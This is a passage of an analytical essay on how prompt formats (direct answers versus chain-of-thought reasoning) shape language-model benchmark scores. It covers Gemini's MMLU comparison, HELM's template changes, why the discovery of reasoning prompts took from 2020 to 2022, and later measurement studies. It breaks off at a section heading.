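Google's launch of Gemini in December 2023 is a well-known example of comparing scores obtained by different methods. A table in the announcement listed MMLU scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, the largest model, and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, with small labels showing that the methods differed. OpenAI had obtained GPT-4's score with five examples and direct answers. For Gemini Ultra, Google had the model write 32 chains of thought per question and took the most common answer if enough of them agreed. If they did not, it used the answer the model gave without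 reasoning.

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also has scores for both models under matching methods, in percent:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, direct answer | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Most common answer from 32 chains | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| The same, with a direct answer when the chains disagree | 90.0 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 was ahead under the first two methods and Gemini Ultra under the third. The lead in the announcement can be split into a difference between the models and a difference between the methods:

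> 90.0 − 86.4 = (83.7 − 86.4) + (90.0 − 83.7) = −2.7 + 6.3 = 3.6

With direct answers, Gemini Ultra was 2.7 points behind GPT-4. The change of method added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score, but the announcement gave GPT-4's score without that change. Google also presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, but it passed the experts' estimated score of 89.8% only with the third method.

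The third method is a legitimate way to use a model, and Google did test GPT-4 with it. The mistake was to put 90.0 next to 86.4. A suite with a fixed template would have prevented this, but a direct-answer template would have produced only the first row, so readers would not have seen that Gemini Ultra could reach 90%. Publishing all three rows avoids both problems but requires many more runs.

### How HELM's prompts changed

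In the same month, Liang, Mai and colleagues introduced *HELM Lite*, a smaller successor to the original suite. They kept the five examples and listed a chain of thought for only two benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. MMLU, the medical exam questions in MedQA and the legal questions in LegalBench remained ordinary multiple-choice tests. HELM Lite's five MMLU subjects, unchanged from the original suite, include abstract algebra, chemistry and econometrics, where writing out the steps is likely to help.

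By then, the single template already had exceptions. Unlike a base model in 2020, which might have needed prompting to reason, GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 tended to reply at length and ignore the format of the examples. For tasks with written answers, the HELM team therefore wrapped the prompts for these models in extra instructions, which ended "It is critical to follow the format of the preceding outputs!" This meant writing out steps on GSM8K, where the examples contained them, and leaving them out on tasks with short reference answers.

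The instructions did not always work. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 overall, which Liang and colleagues attributed to its weaker instruction-following, yet it had the best score of any model on MedQA. They noted that some HELM scores were lower than those the developers reported. Developers sometimes used extra chain-of-thought prompting or combined several replies, which the HELM team avoided "to keep things simple and consistent". It was hard to tell how much of the gap these methods explained, because developers often did not publish their prompts.

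More exceptions followed in 2024. According to Stanford CRFM's *Releases*, version 0.5.1 of the software added a default instruction for Claude 3 on multiple-choice questions. This matches Mai and Liang's request for a single letter on MMLU.

The larger change came in March 2025 with HELM Capabilities, which ranked 22 models on five benchmarks. Stanford CRFM dropped the solved examples and used zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts for both of its multiple-choice tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. MMLU-Pro had no official prompt of this kind, so the team reused the one from GPQA. They also had to widen the rule for finding the final answer, because models wrote it in bold or added text after the letter. All the models still got the same template, which shows that a suite can standardise its prompts and let models reason.

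A common template within one suite does not make its scores comparable with those of other suites. Stanford CRFM set its MMLU-Pro results beside those from Hugging Face's ranking and from the benchmark's own ranking. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | HELM Capabilities | Hugging Face | MMLU-Pro's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.9 | Not tested | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 68.8 | Not tested | 75.9 |
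| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 47.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.3 | 51.4 | 71.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 44.0 | 38.7 | 56.3 |

The order of Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3 differs between two rankings, as does the order of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Hugging Face used likelihood scoring for MMLU-Pro, which doesn't let models reason before answering. The seven models that both Hugging Face and HELM tested all scored lower on Hugging Face, by between 3.7 and 16 points. The prompt may account for much of that gap, but probably not all of it, because HELM also used a sample of 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 questions and ran compressed versions of the Llama and Qwen models.

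Not all later HELM rankings used the new approach. In September 2025, Stanford CRFM published a ranking for long documents whose question-answering prompts end by telling the model to give only the answer and "not output any other words". One sample question asks for the address of the pub whose landlord is Mick Carter, a character in a British soap opera. The model has to find the pub's name in one document and its address in another, so writing down the name first could help. GPT-4.1 scored 70% on questions that combine documents like this and 88% on questions that need only one. Questions that combine documents are harder in any case, so the gap does not show how much the instruction lowered scores.

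In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* went further by switching off reasoning in models where it was optional and leaving out models that always reason. The team explains that it used zero-shot prompts to make the tasks harder, but gives no reason for excluding reasoning. Excluding it treats the tested models alike and saves money. But HELM's original design at least let models take part in tests that did not suit them, while this ranking leaves out some models entirely and tests others, such as Qwen3, without an ability their developers trained into them.

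HELM's rankings will probably stay as they are. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that volunteers have maintained the software since June 1, 2026, and that the rankings will receive no new evaluations. The MMLU-Pro and GPQA scores from reasoning prompts therefore remain beside older direct-answer scores, and anyone comparing scores across the rankings has to check which kind of prompt produced them.

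## Whether the protocols explain the delay from 2020 to 2022

Each part of the standard procedure could keep written reasoning out of a benchmark score, but that explains the delay only if GPT-3 already had an ability that direct answers missed. The early models may have had little such ability. Researchers may also have tried written steps and seen them fail, or nobody may have thought of the idea. The last possibility is the easiest to check, because people were posting examples of written steps within about two months of the GPT-3 paper.

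### What users found in July 2020

Many of the first people to use GPT-3 outside OpenAI used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose paid "Dragon" mode ran on the model. Players type whatever they like, and the model continues the story. In July 2020, Marginal Revolution published a reader's email, in the post *GPT-3, etc*, about players who used custom prompts to talk to the model about things outside the game. One player reported getting it to write code, teach pharmacology and translate poetry, though the reader added "if the author is to be believed".

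Some players had characters work through problems. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, includes several 2020 threads from the anonymous message board 4chan. In one, a player got a character from a visual novel to do arithmetic. The directory also lists two posts from 17 July 2020 by the Twitter user kleptid, one of which describes teaching GPT-3 to check possible answers one by one. Another user had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses to its answers.

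The forum post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes a similar experiment in much more detail. Its author asked GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers recursively, by repeating one small step. The first method GPT-3 generated involved taking an item from an empty list. When the author asked how that would work, GPT-3 replied that it couldn't, and after another request it generated a different method. The author then split the task between two copies of GPT-3. One removed the first number from the list, and the other added that number to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21.

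This is an example of a model using intermediate results, but it is weak evidence that the steps improved accuracy. The author chose how to divide the work and passed the results from one copy to the other. All four additions were easy enough for GPT-3 to do directly, since it got 100% on two-digit addition in OpenAI's tests. The post also has no comparison with a prompt that asks only for the total.

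The failures in the post are just as informative. GPT-3 gave 5 for 0 plus 4. It gave 483 instead of 493 for 455 plus 38, although its output included a claim to have remembered the carry. After a correction it got two sums right, then gave 1241 for 115 plus 23. The author admitted almost quitting several times. One reader pasted the same opening question into AI Dungeon and got a much less useful reply. Another warned that people would mostly share the examples in which the human's contribution was hardest to see.

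Players could also ask for a new reply whenever they disliked one. A commenter under the post recommended doing this until the model produced a good answer, and then using that answer as an example for the next question. If a model is right with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-3 got 21.3% of the combined operations on one-digit numbers right. At that rate, a player would see at least one correct answer about 70% of the time with five tries and about 91% of the time with ten. The forum poster was more careful and reported only two retries in the full run, both after replies that were not answers.

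Branwen was more willing to accept selected examples as evidence. In *GPT 3*, a page of experiments that he began in June 2020 and later expanded, he argues that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", because another prompt may work where one fails. His strongest example is WiC, the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance in OpenAI's tests. He reports that better prompts raised the score above 70%, and the directory lists a 2020 attempt at 69% on the development set. Trying many prompts on the same labelled questions leads to an overestimate of the best one's accuracy, but probably not by 20 points.

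Branwen's argument is right about whether a model can do a task at all. But a benchmark measures how often the model succeeds, and a collection of good replies is almost no evidence of that. A sceptical researcher who read the posts in July 2020 could reasonably have remained unconvinced. Still, the posts gave good reason to test the idea on a few hundred questions, which would have taken little work.

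The story reached a wider audience in April 2026, when The Atlantic published "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'" by the journalist Alex Reisner. In his summary, the AI industry "is just copying a trick" that the gamers invented in 2020. The dates support the claim that players used the trick before the chain-of-thought paper, but they don't establish that researchers copied it, because researchers' own work with written steps began before GPT-3.

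### What researchers had tried by the end of 2021

In 2017, Ling and colleagues published *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, with about 100,000 algebra problems and written explanations of the solutions. They trained a model to produce the explanation before the answer. Wei and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner of their own. Researchers in 2020 could therefore have got the idea that a neural network might do better at algebra if it wrote out the steps from published work, without a games forum.

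With GPT-3, a prompt alone might now be enough to make a model reason in steps. Reynolds and McDonell made this point in February 2021 in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They explained that if a question forces the model to answer in its first token, the model has only one pass through its layers to work out the answer. They recommended prompts that spread the problem over more text, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

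When Kojima and colleagues tried that sentence on MultiArith in 2022, text-davinci-002 scored 72.2%, only 6.5 points below its score with their own phrase. So a good general-purpose reasoning prompt was in print 15 months before anyone published its benchmark score. Reynolds and McDonell had illustrated the idea with examples, but what they measured was translation. *GPT 3* recounts that OpenAI's ten-example prompt for French did worse than a plain layout with no examples. They used this result to argue that the GPT-3 paper had underestimated the model. This was a strong argument about prompts in general, but it included no figure for reasoning.

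A month later, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced 12,500 competition problems with full worked solutions. Accuracy ranged from 3.0% to 6.9%, with the best score coming from a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained further on mathematics. Accuracy fell when models wrote out a solution before giving the answer.

This was a proper test of the idea, by people who had designed their dataset to make it possible, and the idea failed. Readers had some reason to conclude that written steps did not help. But the problems were so hard for the models of the time that most chains would have contained an error well before the end. The top-scoring model was also less than a hundredth of the size of the largest GPT-3, which further limits that conclusion. Even much larger models struggled for a while. Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022) later gave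 PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, prompts containing worked solutions, and it solved only 8.8% of the problems. So direct-answer testing on MATH probably missed very little in 2021.

Easier problems gave the opposite result. In October 2021, the OpenAI team that introduced GSM8K compared two ways of training a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write the whole solution, and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. The company that made GPT-3 had therefore measured an almost fourfold difference. But this difference came from further training on thousands of solutions, and the paper's main proposal was a second model that picks the best of many attempts.

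The next month, *Show Your Work* (Nye et al., 2021) tested models that wrote intermediate calculations in a "scratchpad". One task was to evaluate a polynomial. For 2x² + 3x − 5 at x = 4, the steps would be 32, 12 and −5, and the total 39. With a few examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% when the examples included the steps. After further training, a smaller model got 31.8% right when it answered directly and 50.7% when it wrote out the steps.

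The few-shot half of Nye and colleagues' scratchpad experiment already used a reasoning prompt, because it changed only the examples and not the model's weights. That result came 18 months after the GPT-3 paper, so the delay is 18 months rather than 24. Nye and colleagues presented the method as a way to run algorithms and computer programs step by step, and their scratchpads have a fixed, formal layout. Two months later, Wei and colleagues used ordinary sentences and showed that the method worked on a wide range of standard benchmarks.

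The record therefore shows that people had already thought of written steps. It partly supports the explanation that researchers tried them and failed, though the clear published failure was on very difficult problems. Testing the largest GPT-3 on an ordinary set of word problems, with worked solutions in the prompt, would have been a simple experiment, but the record contains none from 2020 or most of 2021.

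### Gains by model size and training

Later researchers ran that experiment on many models, which makes it possible to estimate what it would have found. Wei and colleagues compared few-shot prompts with and without written steps. These are some of their GSM8K accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With written steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
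| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| text-curie-001 | about 7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | about 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | Not published | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

LaMDA is a Google model built for dialogue, and text-curie-001 is a smaller instruction-tuned relative of text-davinci-002.

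Writing out reasoning steps made the small models perform slightly worse. Wei and colleagues found that these models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no logical sense, which would explain the drop. A researcher who tried a reasoning prompt in 2020 or 2021 on a model of up to about 8 billion parameters would most likely have seen no benefit, no matter how good the parser or how high the token limit. Most researchers outside a few companies had nothing larger to work with, and OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021.

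Size alone does not explain the differences in gains, because PaLM gained 20 points with 62 billion parameters while LaMDA gained 8 with more than twice as many. Instruction training alone cannot explain them either, because code-davinci-002 gained more than text-davinci-002 even though only the latter was trained on instructions. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, so both were trained on a great deal of code. Many people suspect that the code helped, but the table cannot show whether it did, because the models also differ in the amount and quality of their other training text.

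None of the rows shows the GPT-3 of 2020. Wei and colleagues labelled their OpenAI models "GPT-3", which makes it easy to read the 31-point gain as a fact about the original model. Kojima and colleagues tested the original separately on MultiArith. The table sets its accuracies, in percent, beside those of text-davinci-002:

| Prompt | Original GPT-3, 175 billion | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
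| No examples, direct answer | 3.3 | 17.7 |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 78.7 |
| Examples with answers only | 8.1 | 33.8 |
| Examples with written steps | 44.3 | 93.0 |

This is the most important evidence on whether GPT-3 had ability that direct-answer prompts missed, and on this benchmark it clearly did. With worked examples, the original model solved about 266 of the 600 problems, compared with about 49 when the examples contained only answers. The phrase alone helped much less, and the model still got four out of five problems wrong. OPT, another base model, also handled plain requests badly. The three smaller original GPT-3 models solved fewer than 7% of the problems with every prompt.

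OpenAI could have run this experiment before it published the GPT-3 paper in 2020. MultiArith dates from 2015, and a handful of worked examples fits easily in GPT-3's context window.

MultiArith alone is a narrow basis for a general claim, though, and it is close to an ideal case, because each problem needs two or more calculations of a kind GPT-3 could already do. On two of the three textual tasks that Ye and Durrett tested, the original GPT-3 did slightly worse when it explained before answering. LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, perhaps the closest match to GPT-3 among Wei and colleagues' base models, lost 5 points on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options. Its score fell to 20.6%, about what guessing would give. The original GPT-3 had a substantial hidden ability in simple multi-step arithmetic, but probably not much hidden ability elsewhere.

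### What the launch papers tested

The largest gains came with the next generation of models, so it matters how their developers tested them. OpenAI described its instruction-tuned models in March 2022 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, usually called the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues mainly tested whether people preferred the models' replies. Human labellers compared different models' complete replies to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's service, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

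Labellers judged the outputs with no parser or one-token limit, so they could have rewarded a model for showing its working. But few of the prompts were likely to call for it. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of them, followed by general questions, brainstorming and chat. The paper's list of uses has no category for mathematics.

Ouyang and colleagues also ran public benchmarks for truthfulness, toxic language, social bias, reading, translation, summarisation and common sense, but none for mathematical word problems. They scored DROP, the closest to a multi-step test, by F1, so a model that wrote two sentences of correct working before its answer would have lost most of the credit.

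"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" used these benchmarks to check whether training on human preferences had damaged abilities that GPT-3 already had. Performance did fall on some of them, including DROP. Repeating old tests was a sensible way to look for lost abilities, but it would be hard to discover a new ability that way. Two months later, Kojima and colleagues got their well-known "Let's think step by step" result from text-davinci-002, a later member of the same model family.

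Google's PaLM paper of April 2022 reported the usual direct-answer tests, including most of those in the GPT-3 paper, and presented reasoning results separately. On GSM8K, the largest PaLM model scored 17% without a chain of thought and 54% with one. Using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in its steps raised its score to 58%, above the previous record of 55%. OpenAI had set that record with a GPT-3 model trained on GSM8K and a second model that checked its solutions.

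The PaLM paper showed in one table how much the prompt mattered. It probably differed from OpenAI's paper in this respect because PaLM's developers already knew which prompt to try. The chain-of-thought paper came from Google, and its first author, Jason Wei, was also an author of the PaLM paper. The developers also had a strong incentive to show that the prompt worked on their model. The old protocols did not stop them, since they could add a test. This suggests that the protocols were much less of an obstacle once someone had a clear result.

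Developers also missed abilities that had nothing to do with answer formats. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (2023), a note by Andy Matuschak, quotes Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, recalling that the company learned from a user's tweet that the model could make websites in JavaScript. Following the researcher Samuel Bowman, the note also lists chain-of-thought reasoning as an ability that people discovered long after GPT-3 was developed. A model that accepts any text can do more things than its developers will think to test, so some delay was likely under any protocol.

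### The explanations for each generation of models

For models of up to about 8 billion parameters, the delay can be explained simply by the fact that reasoning prompts didn't help, at least without further training. The prompts left scores unchanged or lowered them, so direct-answer testing concealed little or nothing and mainly saved time. Most of the models that academic researchers could run in 2020 and 2021 were in this size range.

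The case that the protocols explain the delay is strongest for the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reasoning prompts would have improved its results on word problems from the day it was released. Everyone who used OpenAI's few-shot format on such problems would have missed this gain, and the low scores seemed to confirm that the model could not reason. But the format can explain only why routine testing missed the gain, not why nobody deliberately tried something else, when users had posted examples in July 2020 and Reynolds and McDonell had diagnosed the problem by February 2021.

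The other settings seem more likely to have discouraged casual trials of worked examples than to have made a serious one fail. For the original GPT-3 on MultiArith, worked examples would have scored higher than bare answers as long as more than about 18% of the correct solutions they produced (8.1 ÷ 44.3) survived the token limit and the parser. A clumsy parser would easily have kept that many, but a five-token limit or a parser that took the first number would not. Anyone who wrote worked examples by hand, though, would presumably have looked at a few replies and noticed such a fault.

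Attention and access probably mattered at least as much as the protocols. Few people could query the largest model, and many of those who could were using it for poetry, chatbots and code. Researchers interested in mathematics tended to assume that a model needed further training, as in the work on MATH and GSM8K. The people who did prompt models to write out steps were often hobbyists, who had no reason to test their prompts on 600 word problems and publish the results.

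Reasoning prompts helped the instruction-tuned and code-trained models of 2022 far more than earlier ones, and these larger gains were found with very little delay. OpenAI released text-davinci-002 in early 2022, when the chain-of-thought paper was already out or about to appear, and Kojima and colleagues published their result in May. The 61-point gain that makes the two-year delay look strange comes from a model that was only months old. On the model that existed throughout those two years, the same phrase added about 16 points, and worked examples added about 36.

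### A test that would settle the matter

The missing experiment is still possible in principle, if OpenAI has kept the 2020 version of GPT-3. A good test would use benchmarks that existed at the time, such as MultiArith, DROP, the arithmetic problems from the GPT-3 paper and the mathematical subjects in MMLU. Its designers would fix the worked examples in advance, so that nobody could choose them by their results, and run each benchmark under three conditions:

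> A = accuracy with direct-answer prompts and the settings of 2020
>
> B = accuracy with reasoning prompts and the settings of 2020
>
> C = accuracy with reasoning prompts and suitable settings

For the third condition, the model would have room to finish, and a parser would look for the answer at the end. For benchmarks that originally used likelihood scoring, the second condition would mean adding the worked examples but still scoring the options straight after the question. Two differences then separate the explanations:

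> ability that direct answers missed = C − A
>
> ability that the old settings would have concealed from someone who tried = C − B

If C is no higher than A on most benchmarks, the early model gained little from reasoning prompts that the protocols could have hidden, and MultiArith is an exception. If C is well above A but B is not, a researcher who changed only the prompt would have seen it fail, and the protocols explain much of the delay. If B is also well above A, an ordinary trial would have revealed the gain, and the delay occurred because hardly anyone with access ran one.

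A sample of 600 questions is large enough, since a difference like that between 8.1% and 44.3% is uncertain by only about 5 points either way. The small model should be tested under the same conditions as the large one, because a gain in both would point to a fault in the test rather than a hidden ability.

Outsiders cannot run this on GPT-3, because OpenAI withdrew the original models from its service in January 2024. The closest substitute is OPT, whose largest version Meta shared with researchers on request. A result on OPT would be evidence about base models of that generation, but it would not fully settle what GPT-3 could have done, because Zhang and colleagues could not always reproduce GPT-3's scores even with the same prompts. A rerun also cannot reveal trials that people made in 2020 and 2021 but never published. OpenAI's records of early queries would be better evidence of those.

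## How much accuracy direct-answer prompts miss

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) compared direct-answer and reasoning prompts on six newer models, using seven HELM benchmarks. The models averaged 60.5% with a plain HELM prompt and 66.2% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### HELM with five kinds of prompt

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen3 4B were ordinary instruction-tuned models. OpenAI's o3 Mini was the only reasoning model. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four medical ones. Models calculate values from a patient's notes in MedCalc-Bench, find errors in clinical text in Medec, and answer exam questions in HeadQA and MedBullets.

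The baseline prompt had HELM's instruction but no solved examples and no request to reason. Aali and colleagues put the same instruction into the layout of DSPy, a framework for building prompts, and tested that layout with and without a request for reasoning. They also had two programs search for better prompts. BFRS tries out random sets of solved examples, and MIPROv2 looks for better instructions as well. These are the average scores over the seven benchmarks, in percent:

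| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 57.2 | 47.8 |
| DSPy layout, no request | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 49.3 |
| DSPy layout, chain of thought | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 72.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 |
| BFRS | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 60.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 73.1 | 62.1 | 60.4 |

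Across all six models, the new layout raised the average from 60.5% to 61.4%, and asking for reasoning raised it to 66.2%. The two search programs together averaged 66.3%, barely higher than the reasoning prompt, although their prompts were over 1,700 tokens longer than the baseline and the reasoning prompt was only 164 tokens longer.

Qwen3 4B gained the most, 12.6 points with its best prompt and 11.2 with the simple reasoning prompt. The smallest gain was o3 Mini's 2.3 points, which came from the new layout alone. Asking o3 Mini to reason lowered its score by half a point.

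Changes on single benchmarks were often larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% on MedCalc-Bench with the baseline prompt, 20.6% with the new layout and 35.3% when it also had to reason. It appeared to be 13 points worse than o3 Mini at medical calculation with the baseline prompt, but one point better with the reasoning prompt, a lead well within the margin of error.

The order of the six models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best prompt. On MMLU-Pro, for example, o3 Mini led Claude by 77.1% to 76.3% at baseline, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with the best prompts. Leads this small could easily be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of about three points.

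### How far to trust the gain

Picking each model's best prompt by its test score exaggerates the gain, because the winner is partly the prompt that got lucky. Suppose five prompts are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%, and each runs on 1,000 questions:

> standard error of one score = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.5 points
>
> expected lead of the highest of five scores over the true value ≈ 1.16 × 1.5 ≈ 1.8 points

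The second line assumes that the five scores vary independently. But all the prompts are tested on the same questions, so their errors partly coincide and the exaggeration is smaller. Aali and colleagues did not let the two search programs use the test questions, but their headline gain of 6% still compares the baseline with whichever prompt scored highest on the test.

Comparing the baseline with the single chain-of-thought prompt avoids this problem and gives a gain of 5.7 points, or 4.8 after subtracting the effect of the layout. So choosing the best prompt had little effect on the result here. The rankings also change on the same five benchmarks if every model gets the chain-of-thought prompt.

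The choice of baseline is a more serious limitation. HELM supports several kinds of prompt, and Aali and colleagues describe their baseline as one of several configurations. HELM Capabilities was already using reasoning prompts for MMLU-Pro and GPQA in March 2025. The gain therefore measures how much accuracy a direct-answer template misses. HELM's later rankings missed less than that on those two tests.

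The study may also underestimate the benefit of reasoning because it kept outputs below 200 tokens, which leaves little room to reason through a graduate-level science question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 89.0% on GSM8K with its reasoning prompt, while Sun and colleagues got 94.9% from the older Llama-3.1-70B with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The two studies used different prompts and parsers, so the token limit may not explain the whole difference.

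### Which tasks gain from written steps

The benefit of reasoning varied widely between benchmarks. The table shows Aali and colleagues' results for the DSPy layout with and without the request for reasoning, as percentages averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Without request | With request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench | 18.0 | 27.6 | +9.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.3 | 72.3 | +7.0 |
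| GPQA | 52.7 | 57.6 | +4.9 |
| MedBullets | 65.0 | 69.1 | +4.1 |
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 87.9 | +3.0 |
| HeadQA | 85.5 | 88.2 | +2.7 |
| Medec | 58.2 | 60.5 | +2.3 |

The largest gain was on medical calculation, and the smallest were on exam questions that models mostly got right already and on a test that probably depends on medical knowledge. The gain was surprisingly small on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the subject where written steps first became famous. The models probably wrote out steps even when the prompt did not ask for them.

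This pattern largely agrees with earlier work. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared reasoning prompts with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, and again the large gains were in mathematics and formal logic. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. This is strong evidence of where reasoning helps, but an evaluator cannot use the equals sign to decide in advance which questions need reasoning, because it may appear only in the reply.

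Reasoning prompts also helped on some other tasks. On 13 datasets of knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 comparisons between prompts showed a statistically significant gain after a strict correction for the number of tests. Nearly half of these gains were on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where mathematics questions again accounted for most of the improvement. But 10 of the 14 models also gained on StrategyQA, whose questions need several facts in sequence.

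To find out why calculation benefits so much, the researchers separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models translate each mathematics problem into a short program, such as "(4 * 6) - 5" for the egg problem. The model then either gave the result at once or worked through the program step by step. In a third condition, a computer ran the program.

Models that wrote the program first and then answered immediately got little of the benefit of a full chain of thought. They did much better when they worked through the program in steps, and usually better still when a computer ran it. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which is consistent with GPT-3's trouble with combined operations in 2020.

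Reasoning can also lower scores, as Kojima and colleagues found on CommonsenseQA. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes later tests on cognitive psychology tasks in which chain-of-thought prompts made reasoning models significantly less accurate. Other models also lost accuracy, but less. An evaluator who replaced every direct-answer prompt with a reasoning prompt would therefore underestimate some models on some tasks.

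### Models that reason without being asked

On newer models, the request for reasoning often changes little. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral had special training in mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model that its developers had strengthened in reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without that emphasis. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

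| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |

The phrase added 14 points for Llama but only about two for each other model. Worked examples, which had helped the original GPT-3 a lot on MultiArith, lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that having to copy someone else's style interferes with a model that already writes good solutions. They put Qwen's loss at about five points, but their table includes a result only one point below the score with no examples.

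Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and made them take 20% to 80% longer. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable.

These gains are small because the model reasons whether or not the prompt asks it to, not because reasoning has stopped being useful. Ariel and colleagues measured this by obtaining direct answers in two ways. In the "requested" version, they asked for only the final answer. In the "forced" version, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and cut the reply off after 16 tokens, which left no room to write out any reasoning.

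Let F be a model's accuracy when it has to answer at once, C its accuracy with a chain of thought, and w the share of requested answers that run past 16 tokens. If long replies are as accurate as a chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then:

> accuracy with requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × F + w × C
>
> measured gain from the reasoning prompt ≈ (1 − w) × (C − F)

When w is 1, the measured gain is zero, however much reasoning helps. Reasoning models are close to this case, so o3 Mini mostly reasons under both of the prompts being compared.

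Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off. When asked for only the final answer to MATH-500 problems, the model still gave long replies 79% of the time. The reasoning prompt appeared to add only 2.7 points over requested answers, but it added 16.0 points over forced ones. Since the other 21% of replies were not long, the formula predicts a gain of about 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points over requested answers, close to the measured 2.7.

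The formula failed on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. One reason is that a reply can be long just because the answer is a long name. Even on MATH-500, only 68% of the long replies sampled from all the models contained a real reasoning step, and most of the others just added text. Forcing an answer can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to reasoning, so the 16 points are not a pure measure of the value of reasoning.

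The choice of baseline can change which of two models gains more from reasoning. Among 29 open models, this happened in about one pair in five when direct answers were forced rather than requested. In 16 of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the models from reasoning in the direct-answer condition.

The HELM re-run probably has this problem too. Qwen3 4B scored 80.2% on GSM8K with the baseline prompt, while the 29 open models, some of them much larger, averaged about 25% on mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately. A model as small as Qwen3 4B is unlikely to have done most of the calculations without writing anything down. The 4.8-point gain in that study is therefore probably much smaller than the accuracy that strictly immediate answers would miss.

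GPT-3's example format still suppresses reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five example questions, answered without any working, before each GSM8K question, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy with requested answers fell by 5.7 points. The same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points when the models had to answer immediately, so the examples were useful. The most likely explanation for the loss is that the examples stopped models from writing out steps they would otherwise have written.

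### What evaluators may now fail to vary

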